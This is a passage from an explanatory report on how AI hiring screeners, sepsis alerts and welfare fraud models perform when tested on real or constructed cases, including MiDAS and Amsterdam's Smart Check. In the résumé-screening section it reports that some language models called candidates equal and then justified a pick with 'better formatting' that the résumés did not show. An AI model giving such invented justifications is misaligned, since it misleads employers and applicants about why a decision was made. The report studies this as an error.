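| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The ratio for 46- to 55-year-olds is especially striking because that age group had the highest shortlisting rate, so an audit by age alone would have shown nothing wrong with how the agency treated them.

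Selection rates also don't measure how good the jobs are. The agency matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the data, so there was no shortlisting rate to compare. The agency may have failed to reach or register them, or somebody may have removed their records when preparing the data.

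Part of the contrast between fair totals and unfair details comes from comparing two different stages, since the reassuring figures describe who got hired and the table describes who got shortlisted. The hiring figures are also less reliable because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions after the shortlist. The auditor, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, recommends continuous monitoring, a service such firms could sell. The data give this recommendation some support, since the gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. But shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, which would shrink the gap even if their ratio had stayed the same.

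The audit can't establish who or what caused the disparities. The records contain no skills, qualifications or work experience, so they don't show whether the men on the shortlists were better qualified for those jobs. Gender is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. TalentClue keeps its matching method secret, and the agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms or of the profiles that the platform left out. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did.

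### Disability and accent

All of these tests require information about which group an applicant belongs to, or at least a name that suggests it. No first name suggests that someone is blind or has a stammer, and applicants often have good reasons not to tell an employer. New York City's audit law requires figures only by race and gender. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that bias against disabled applicants remains underexamined.

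The few available results are concerning. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study in which ChatGPT compared résumés that listed a disability-related award with résumés that did not. It ranked those with the award highest only 25% of the time, although an award should count in an applicant's favour. Yashwant and colleagues included both language and disability in their tests, so testers can cover such traits.

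Even a good résumé test would cover only part of the problem. "Disabled" is a much broader category than "Black women", and a hiring process that includes a timed computer game could treat wheelchair users fairly while rejecting nearly everyone with a hand tremor. The bank would learn more by having people with different disabilities try the whole process, and by checking whether those who ask for extra time get it.

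Swapping the names on applications can also miss harm to people with strong accents. Many interview products turn speech into text before they score it, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the teachers' videos. If the speech recognition misheard a teacher with a strong accent, the same mistakes would appear in all eight versions of that teacher's application, so comparing their scores could not reveal the harm.

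The bank could test for this by having people with different accents record the same answers. If their scores differ, it can have someone correct the transcripts and then run the software's scoring again. If the gap disappears, the speech recognition caused it. If the gap remains, the software must be using the sound of the voice as well as the words. The bank does need callers to understand its staff, but it can measure that directly by playing the recordings to customers and asking them what they heard.

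## How well do language models judge job applicants?

A screener that treats every group alike can still pick the wrong people. Outside researchers usually have no job performance records to check its choices against. Some instead invent applicants whose correct ranking they know. Others use a language model in real hiring and track what happens to the applicants.

### Choosing the better of two résumés

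Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used invented applicants in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications, then write a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one, two or three required ones. If an advertisement required telephone experience and preferred Spanish, for example, one candidate might have telephone experience and the other might have both. The second candidate has every qualification the first has, plus Spanish, so the second is the right choice.

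Nine models then judged the pairs and could choose either candidate or decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of the altered résumés. The lower figure in each range below is for the set Claude wrote. The last column covers pairs of equally qualified candidates for software jobs, where declining was the right answer.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
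|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
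| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B rarely picked the weaker candidate, although their accuracy on the hardest pairs looks useless next to the 50% expected from picking at random. Refusals to choose made up 93% of the median model's errors, and only Llama 3.1 8B erred mostly by choosing the wrong candidate. If an employer tossed a coin whenever GPT-4o mini refused to choose, the employer would get the better candidate in roughly three quarters of the hardest pairs, assuming the model made its usual mix of errors on them.

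The effect of a refusal depends on what the employer does next. A recruiter may read both résumés, which takes some of the recruiter's time. But if the software advances neither candidate after a "no preference" answer, the stronger one loses an interview.

Results for equal and unequal pairs need to be read together, because a model that always declined to choose would get every equal pair right and every unequal pair wrong. On software jobs, Gemma 3 12B chose the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94%, but Gemma also picked a winner in most of the equal pairs, while Gemini almost never did. An employer who saw only the results for unequal pairs might choose the cheaper model and miss this difference. Some models' explanations described the candidates as equally qualified, then justified a choice by citing "better formatting", even though the résumés had similar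 formatting.

The wording of the prompt also affected Gemma's results. When the researchers reworded it by hand, Gemma chose correctly in 69% of unequal pairs, down from 96%, but correctly refused to choose in 89% of equal pairs, up from 37%. GPT-5's results hardly changed. Gemma's scores with one prompt therefore may not hold with another, and an employer who writes a different prompt would have to test the model again.

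The equal pairs also included signs of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association for Black or white people. When the researchers made the models choose, several selected white men least often, as in the name-swap studies of recent chatbots. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a difference, even though it was the best at spotting the stronger candidate. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

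### What a constructed answer leaves out

Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct choices in unequal pairs "criterion validity". This figure measures only how often a model agreed with an answer the researchers had built in. They didn't compare the model's choices with a real outcome such as job performance, because nobody in the study had a job.

Real applicants rarely differ so neatly. One may have a degree and the other four years of call-centre experience, and the method gives no right answer for such a pair. It also assumes that the requirements in the advertisement are the ones that matter for the job. If the bank asked for a degree that its call-centre staff don't need, a model that always preferred graduates would get a perfect score.

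As a partial check, the researchers used résumés that real people had posted on Reddit. They added and removed qualifications so that they still knew the right answer, but otherwise left the résumés as untidy as the originals. For software jobs, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 97% to 92%, GPT-4o mini from 80% to 70%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. The test used at most about ten résumés per job, so the exact sizes of these falls are uncertain. In a separate test with fictional nursing applicants, the share fell by an average of six points.

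All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the best of them. Larger and newer models in the study generally did better, so current ones would probably score higher on the same pairs. An employer can test this by running the method on its own job advertisements, which produces new résumés that no model has seen in training. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell which candidate meets more of the listed criteria. That is a useful minimum, which Castleman and colleagues present as necessary but not sufficient.

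A test on pairs also doesn't show whether a system would pick the same people twice. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares a single judgment by a model with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the applicant and the other for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, but not all the same ones. Some of the applications that only one procedure passed didn't pass when the researchers ran that procedure again. The experiment used constructed résumés and can't show which procedure hires better, but it means that the bank couldn't approve a new version of its software just because the pass rate hadn't changed.

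### An AI that interviews call-centre applicants

A language model can also collect information for people to judge. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs were much like the bank's, and the applicants were real.

Between March and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI agent interviewed 40,103 applicants by telephone, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the rest could choose between the two. The agent told applicants it was an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. Applicants who finished the interview then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview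 and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The firm's own recruiters had expected worse results, with 61% predicting in a survey that AI interviews would be of lower quality and 48% predicting lower retention.

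The retention gain came from more people getting offers and starting work, not from new staff staying longer. Of the people who started, 82% were still there after a month in both groups (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, describes a 6% gain in retention among people who had started the job, but in the paper that figure is for people who had accepted an offer, more than a quarter of whom never started.

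Equal retention is still a good result for the AI, because if recruiters had lowered their standards for the people it interviewed, the extra hires would probably have been less likely to start or stay. But a month is a short time, and Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 version measures quality mainly by whether people stayed. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of hired workers. This doesn't show an improvement, and productivity can't be measured for the applicants whom recruiters rejected.

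According to the researchers, the AI's applicants got more offers because the AI collected better information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and its interviews had more of the back-and-forth that was associated with offers in human interviews. The transcripts suggest another reason. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7%. Some of the extra offers may have gone to people whom a recruiter would have dismissed partway through the call.

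When the experiment replaced human interviewers with AI, it also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, whereas those who judged AI interviews had not been on the call. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews fewer low scores and relied more on the language test when deciding. Part of the benefit may therefore come from this separation, which a firm could also achieve with two people. The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so their opinion of AI could also have affected their scores.

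Applicants mostly accepted the change. In a survey that only 14% of those invited completed, applicants found the AI less natural to talk to but were about as willing to recommend the firm as those interviewed by people, and fewer reported sex discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% after human interviews). Among applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that, in further research with the same firm, offering this choice helped the firm and highly skilled applicants but disadvantaged less experienced ones.

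PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the experiment ended.

### AI interviews for junior technical jobs

PSG's AI asked the questions, and recruiters scored the answers. The recruitment platform micro1 uses an AI interviewer that does both. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Better Together*) studied this interviewer in two experiments. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. The AI rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

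The first experiment used 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the interview. Some recruiters saw each applicant's résumé and a keyword-based score, and others also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had chosen whom then interviewed the 140 finalists. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The standard error of the gap is 8.5 percentage points, so the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

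In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job, and the platform invited about three quarters of them to an AI interview. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from this group and 35 from the rest. Of those shortlisted, 54% passed in the AI interview group and 34% in the other, but with so few people a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for résumé scores and other characteristics raised the gap to 26 points, which would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Recruiters using the AI interview also had a larger pool to choose from, which accounted for 4.5 points of the gap in one simulation.

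The report was most useful for junior roles, where résumés were least predictive. In the platform's older records, adding the AI's ratings raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. The ratings may help partly because people exaggerate their skills. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent programmer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgments.

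Both experiments used another interview as the outcome rather than job performance. Someone who talks well about programming might impress both the AI and the hiring manager but still write poor programs. The platform's older records cover only people whom recruiters had already advanced, so the AUC figures are affected by selective labels, meaning that outcomes are missing for everyone else. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

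In the second experiment, 75% of the people invited to the AI interview didn't complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist these dropouts, but in practice ignored them. The interview thus removed 19,133 people from consideration without rating them, and the pass rate of 35 finalists can't show how many of those people were good programmers. The dropouts' résumé scores were only slightly lower than those of people who finished. Dropouts were also less likely to report a new job on LinkedIn five months later (16%, against 22%), so many of them may have been looking less seriously.

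Aka and colleagues report another experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which studied roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess reduced the number who continued by about 53%, and especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants. Even if the AI rates everyone accurately, it can only rate those who stay. AI interviews also move work onto applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that the micro1 interview took applicants about 53 hours for every hour it saved a recruiter.

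### When an interview answer does not settle the matter

Suppose the bank's AI asks an applicant about a difficult caller, and she describes how she stayed calm but not how she solved the problem. Her answer doesn't show whether she can solve callers' problems. A system that has to pass or fail every answer will judge her despite this missing information.

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested rules for withholding a decision. In one method, a language model labeled each answer on three criteria as showing the skill, showing bad practice, or inconclusive. The applicant advanced if the answer met all three criteria and failed if it showed bad practice on any. In most other cases, the system withheld a decision. A stricter version also checked that the model's quoted evidence appeared in the answer. The strictest version compared three wordings of the same answer and withheld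 a decision on all three unless they got the same verdict. A simpler method scored the answer from 1 to 4 on each criterion and withheld a decision when the average was in the middle range.

| Method | Answers decided, out of 216 | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scores | 154 (71%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence for each criterion | 200 (93%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Evidence, with quotations checked | 195 (90%) | 8 (4.1%) |
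| Evidence, quotations and three wordings | 184 (85%) | 7 (3.8%) |

The simple scores disagreed least with the reference verdicts, but they also left the most answers for somebody else to judge. The evidence method produced 46 more decisions than the simple scores and six more disagreements. Seven of its nine disagreements involved answers that Alsayed had designed to be inconclusive, which a system should leave undecided.

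The rule that compares wordings withheld 11 more decisions, but ten of them had agreed with the reference. In each of those ten cases, the model would have advanced two wordings of an answer but not the third, so the rule withheld the decision. The rule had worked better on an earlier set of 216 answers, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld disagreed with the reference.

A language model wrote the answers in place of real applicants, and models from the same family supplied most of the reference verdicts, so the agreement may be inflated. The experiment still usefully illustrates the work that a cautious system leaves for recruiters. If the bank interviewed 10,000 people and its system deferred 15% of them, recruiters would have 1,500 transcripts to read. Unless the bank paid for that time, the deferrals would become rejections by default.

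### Why better interviews do not justify automatic rejection

The studies support different parts of the case for letting software reject people.

| Study | Accurate on new cases | Measures the right quality | Holds for these applicants | Beats the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castleman and colleagues | Yes, for the best models on constructed pairs | Partly: the best models mostly ignored irrelevant details | Not tested | Not tested |
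| Jabarian and Henkel | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for this firm's applicants | Yes, for conducting interviews |
| Aka and colleagues | Yes, for predicting a human interviewer's verdict | Partly: an expert agreed with its skill ratings | Only for those who complete the interview | Probably, for shortlisting junior technical staff |
| Alsayed | Weakly, on invented answers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

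The strongest evidence is for using AI to conduct interviews, and it doesn't show how well AI would decide whom to reject. The PSG experiment compared AI interviews with human ones, but recruiters made the decisions in both cases. To test letting the AI decide, the firm would have needed another group of applicants for whom the AI also made the decision.

In the PSG transcripts, the voice agent had a technical fault in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. A recruiter who opens such a transcript can see that the interview wasn't completed. If the bank ran 10,000 applicants through a similar system and automatically failed everyone without a complete interview, at those rates it would reject about 1,200 people for reasons unrelated to how they would treat a caller. Having a recruiter in the process is a safeguard only if the recruiter reads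 the transcripts, and people often follow a computer's advice.

Software can sometimes select job applicants well. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment by Cowgill (2020) in which an algorithm that could override human hiring decisions affected workers' productivity. Aka and colleagues describe the algorithm as improving on human selection. It was a conventional machine-learning résumé screener, so the result doesn't apply to a prompted chatbot. None of the four studies in the table compares a language model's score for an applicant with how well that person later did the job.

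## What happened in medicine and welfare when systems met real cases?

Hospitals can compare scores with outcomes much more easily than employers can. A bank never learns how a rejected applicant would have treated its callers, but a hospital's records show which patients fell seriously ill, including those the software didn't flag. Welfare offices are in between. They usually learn the truth only about people they investigate, but those people can appeal and the office can reopen their files, so someone can eventually count the false accusations.

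### A sepsis warning that often came too late

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical record software serves about half of American patients, released a model that regularly updates a sepsis risk score for every hospital patient. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

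The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an external validation, a test by independent people on data from a place or time the developer did not use. In the 2021 study, the university's researchers examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found that the tool had an AUC of 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (6.6%). With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model caught 843 of these cases (33%) and missed 1,709. It also raised an alert in 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis (17%). For every 1,000 stays, that works out to about 22 correct alerts and 159 false ones. About 12% of alerts are correct, so staff have to check about eight patients to find one case.

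This gets worse as the condition becomes rarer. In the table, the model's two rates stay at 33% and 17%, and only the frequency of sepsis changes.

| Stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 165 | 85 | 66% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |

A developer who tested the model on equal numbers of septic and healthy patients could truthfully report that two thirds of its alerts were correct. The AUC would not reveal the problem, because it can be the same in all three rows.

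Much of the gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's came from the definition of success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model's target therefore depended on what staff did, as it did for the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

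A second Michigan study, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. The study covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried. That would be a form of leakage, which raises the AUC when a test includes the later scores.

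Epic replied that the 2021 study had used a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more cases, and it wouldn't have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That would have been a real benefit, though with about 38 alerts for each such patient.

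The Michigan studies measured missed cases and false alerts, but neither tested whether patients fared worse because of the model. Harm to patients is therefore an inference, and doctors and nurses were still looking after the patients the model missed. Staff who get many false alerts may also start to ignore the true ones, though the studies didn't measure this. However, Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A model that ranks patients poorly overall could still help if its alerts make staff check on patients sooner.

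### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

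| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Threshold needed (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis. The new version performed only slightly worse when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its internal figures were a reasonable guide.

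Each hospital still needs its own test. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has a higher AUC than Oregon, but a smaller share of its flags are correct because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The figures also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The model can't score these patients reliably.

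The choice of patients and definition affects the AUC too. Before deciding whether to use the new version, the Mass General Brigham hospitals ran it without showing staff the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for three standard definitions of sepsis. The model was trained on the definition that gave 0.89. But about two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people whom doctors sent home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish, the AUC for the definition it was trained on was 0.75.

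Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger difference within a single set of scores. Researchers usually judge such a model by each patient's highest score. The AUC at the Tufts hospitals was 0.86 by that method, with six false alerts for every true one. But staff get alerts throughout a patient's stay. When the researchers checked the scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts used Epic's version as shipped, without local training. Mass General Brigham's retrained version had an AUC of 0.84 on a broadly similar test, so retraining may explain part of the difference.

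None of these three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a computer system that could decide without human help that someone had committed fraud. According to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, the agency programmed it with "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules. Its decisions did not come from patterns learned from data.

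According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one of the rules in MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over every week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. MiDAS would attribute $500 to each of the 13 weeks, so her claim would look false for all eight weeks without work.

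MiDAS then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to respond. Certain answers, or no reply, led to an automatic finding of fraud. According to another opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS also handled collection, which included seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

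MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases before Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic decisions in August 2015. A state review of some of these cases found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In a later review, the agency had rechecked 14,454 fraud findings by May 2017 and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%), according to the State of Michigan (2017). Averaging wages over a quarter had caused the errors in 72% of the reversed findings.

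Neither percentage is an error rate for all 53,633 cases. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of fraud decisions were upheld on appeal. That figure is even less representative, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. The best overall figure is probably the agency's estimate, reported by Michigan Public (2023), that computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people.

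People wrote the rules, so the failure can't be blamed on machine learning. The agency skipped a simple test, which was to have staff investigate a sample of flagged cases by hand before it accused anyone. Even at the lower error rate of 47.5%, about 24 cases in a sample of 50 would have been wrongly flagged.

Much of the harm is documented. Michigan's unemployment agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, or about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. The settlement covers only people who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend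 themselves. The Detroit Free Press's *Judge* (2021) reports that the penalties forced some people into bankruptcy, but doesn't give a number. There were probably wider effects on families, but these have not been measured.

### Earlier failures in the Netherlands

Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. It is uncertain how much of this was due to an algorithm. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that an algorithm played a leading role, but in a more technical account it calls the extent of that role unclear.

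Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. From 2017 to 2021, the city typically investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Its own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If random checks found a problem in 10 of every 100 cases, checks guided by the model would find one in 15 of every 100.

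Rotterdam had also written code to check whether the model singled out particular groups, but never ran it. Lighthouse found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch. Lighthouse could measure who came under suspicion, but without investigation results for each group, it could only infer who was wrongly suspected.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to do the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find significant errors in a larger share of their applications.

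The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

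The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias as the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

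The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications that hadn't deserved it. This weakened the link the model had learned between wrongdoing and features more common among migrants. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city's bias analysis didn't cover parenthood.

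In internal tests, Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city reported in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. An advisory council that included welfare recipients still wanted the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

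In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months.

| | First model | After reweighting | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags by nationality | Non-Western nationals almost twice as likely as Western | Almost equal | Dutch nationals more likely than others |
| Wrongful flags by sex | Men 14% more likely | City made no correction | Women 22% more likely |
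| Compared with caseworkers | More biased against vulnerable groups | 20% more accurate in internal tests | No better at finding cases to investigate |

The number of investigations rose, although the system was meant to reduce it. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it. A threshold that works for a set of cases in which half have problems will flag too many people when few cases do, as happened with the sepsis alerts.

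The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The published accounts don't give the rates needed to tell which example is closer to what happened.

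Accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare their biases side by side. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that Smart Check did no better would depend on a comparison with the caseworkers' earlier record, and differences between the applicants might explain some of the change.

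In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but acknowledged that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam's tests before the pilot were misleading about both bias and performance, even though the city had been far more careful than Michigan or Rotterdam. The developers had corrected the model for a bias they found in past cases, but they could check the correction only on past cases. They had not yet tested the final version on new applicants.

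The pilot provided that test, and it succeeded in the sense that it revealed the problems after about 1,600 applications and the city acted on them. MiDAS, by contrast, had flagged more than 50,000 cases before Michigan switched off its automatic decisions.

The pilot involved real people, some of whom faced unnecessary scrutiny. The wrongful flags were measured, but the resulting stress and late payments are inferred. According to the register, an employee first checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, which should have limited the harm. After the pilot, the city returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own figures had shown that they were biased too.

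## Are human decision-makers a worse alternative?

An employer that rejects a flawed system still has to choose people somehow. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who were biased too, and the bank would go back to recruiters who skim résumés. If those people choose badly, waiting for better evidence about the software also has a downside.

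### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. Clinical prediction is any informal judgment by a specialist, including a recruiter. Statistical prediction follows a fixed rule based on how similar cases turned out. In Meehl's comparison, both methods use the same information about each person to predict one of a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released.

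The earliest example Meehl found comes from Illinois in the 1920s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and gave each prisoner one point for every factor that applied to him. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men.

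| | Correct when predicting good behaviour on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. They also produced an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists could say "uncertain".

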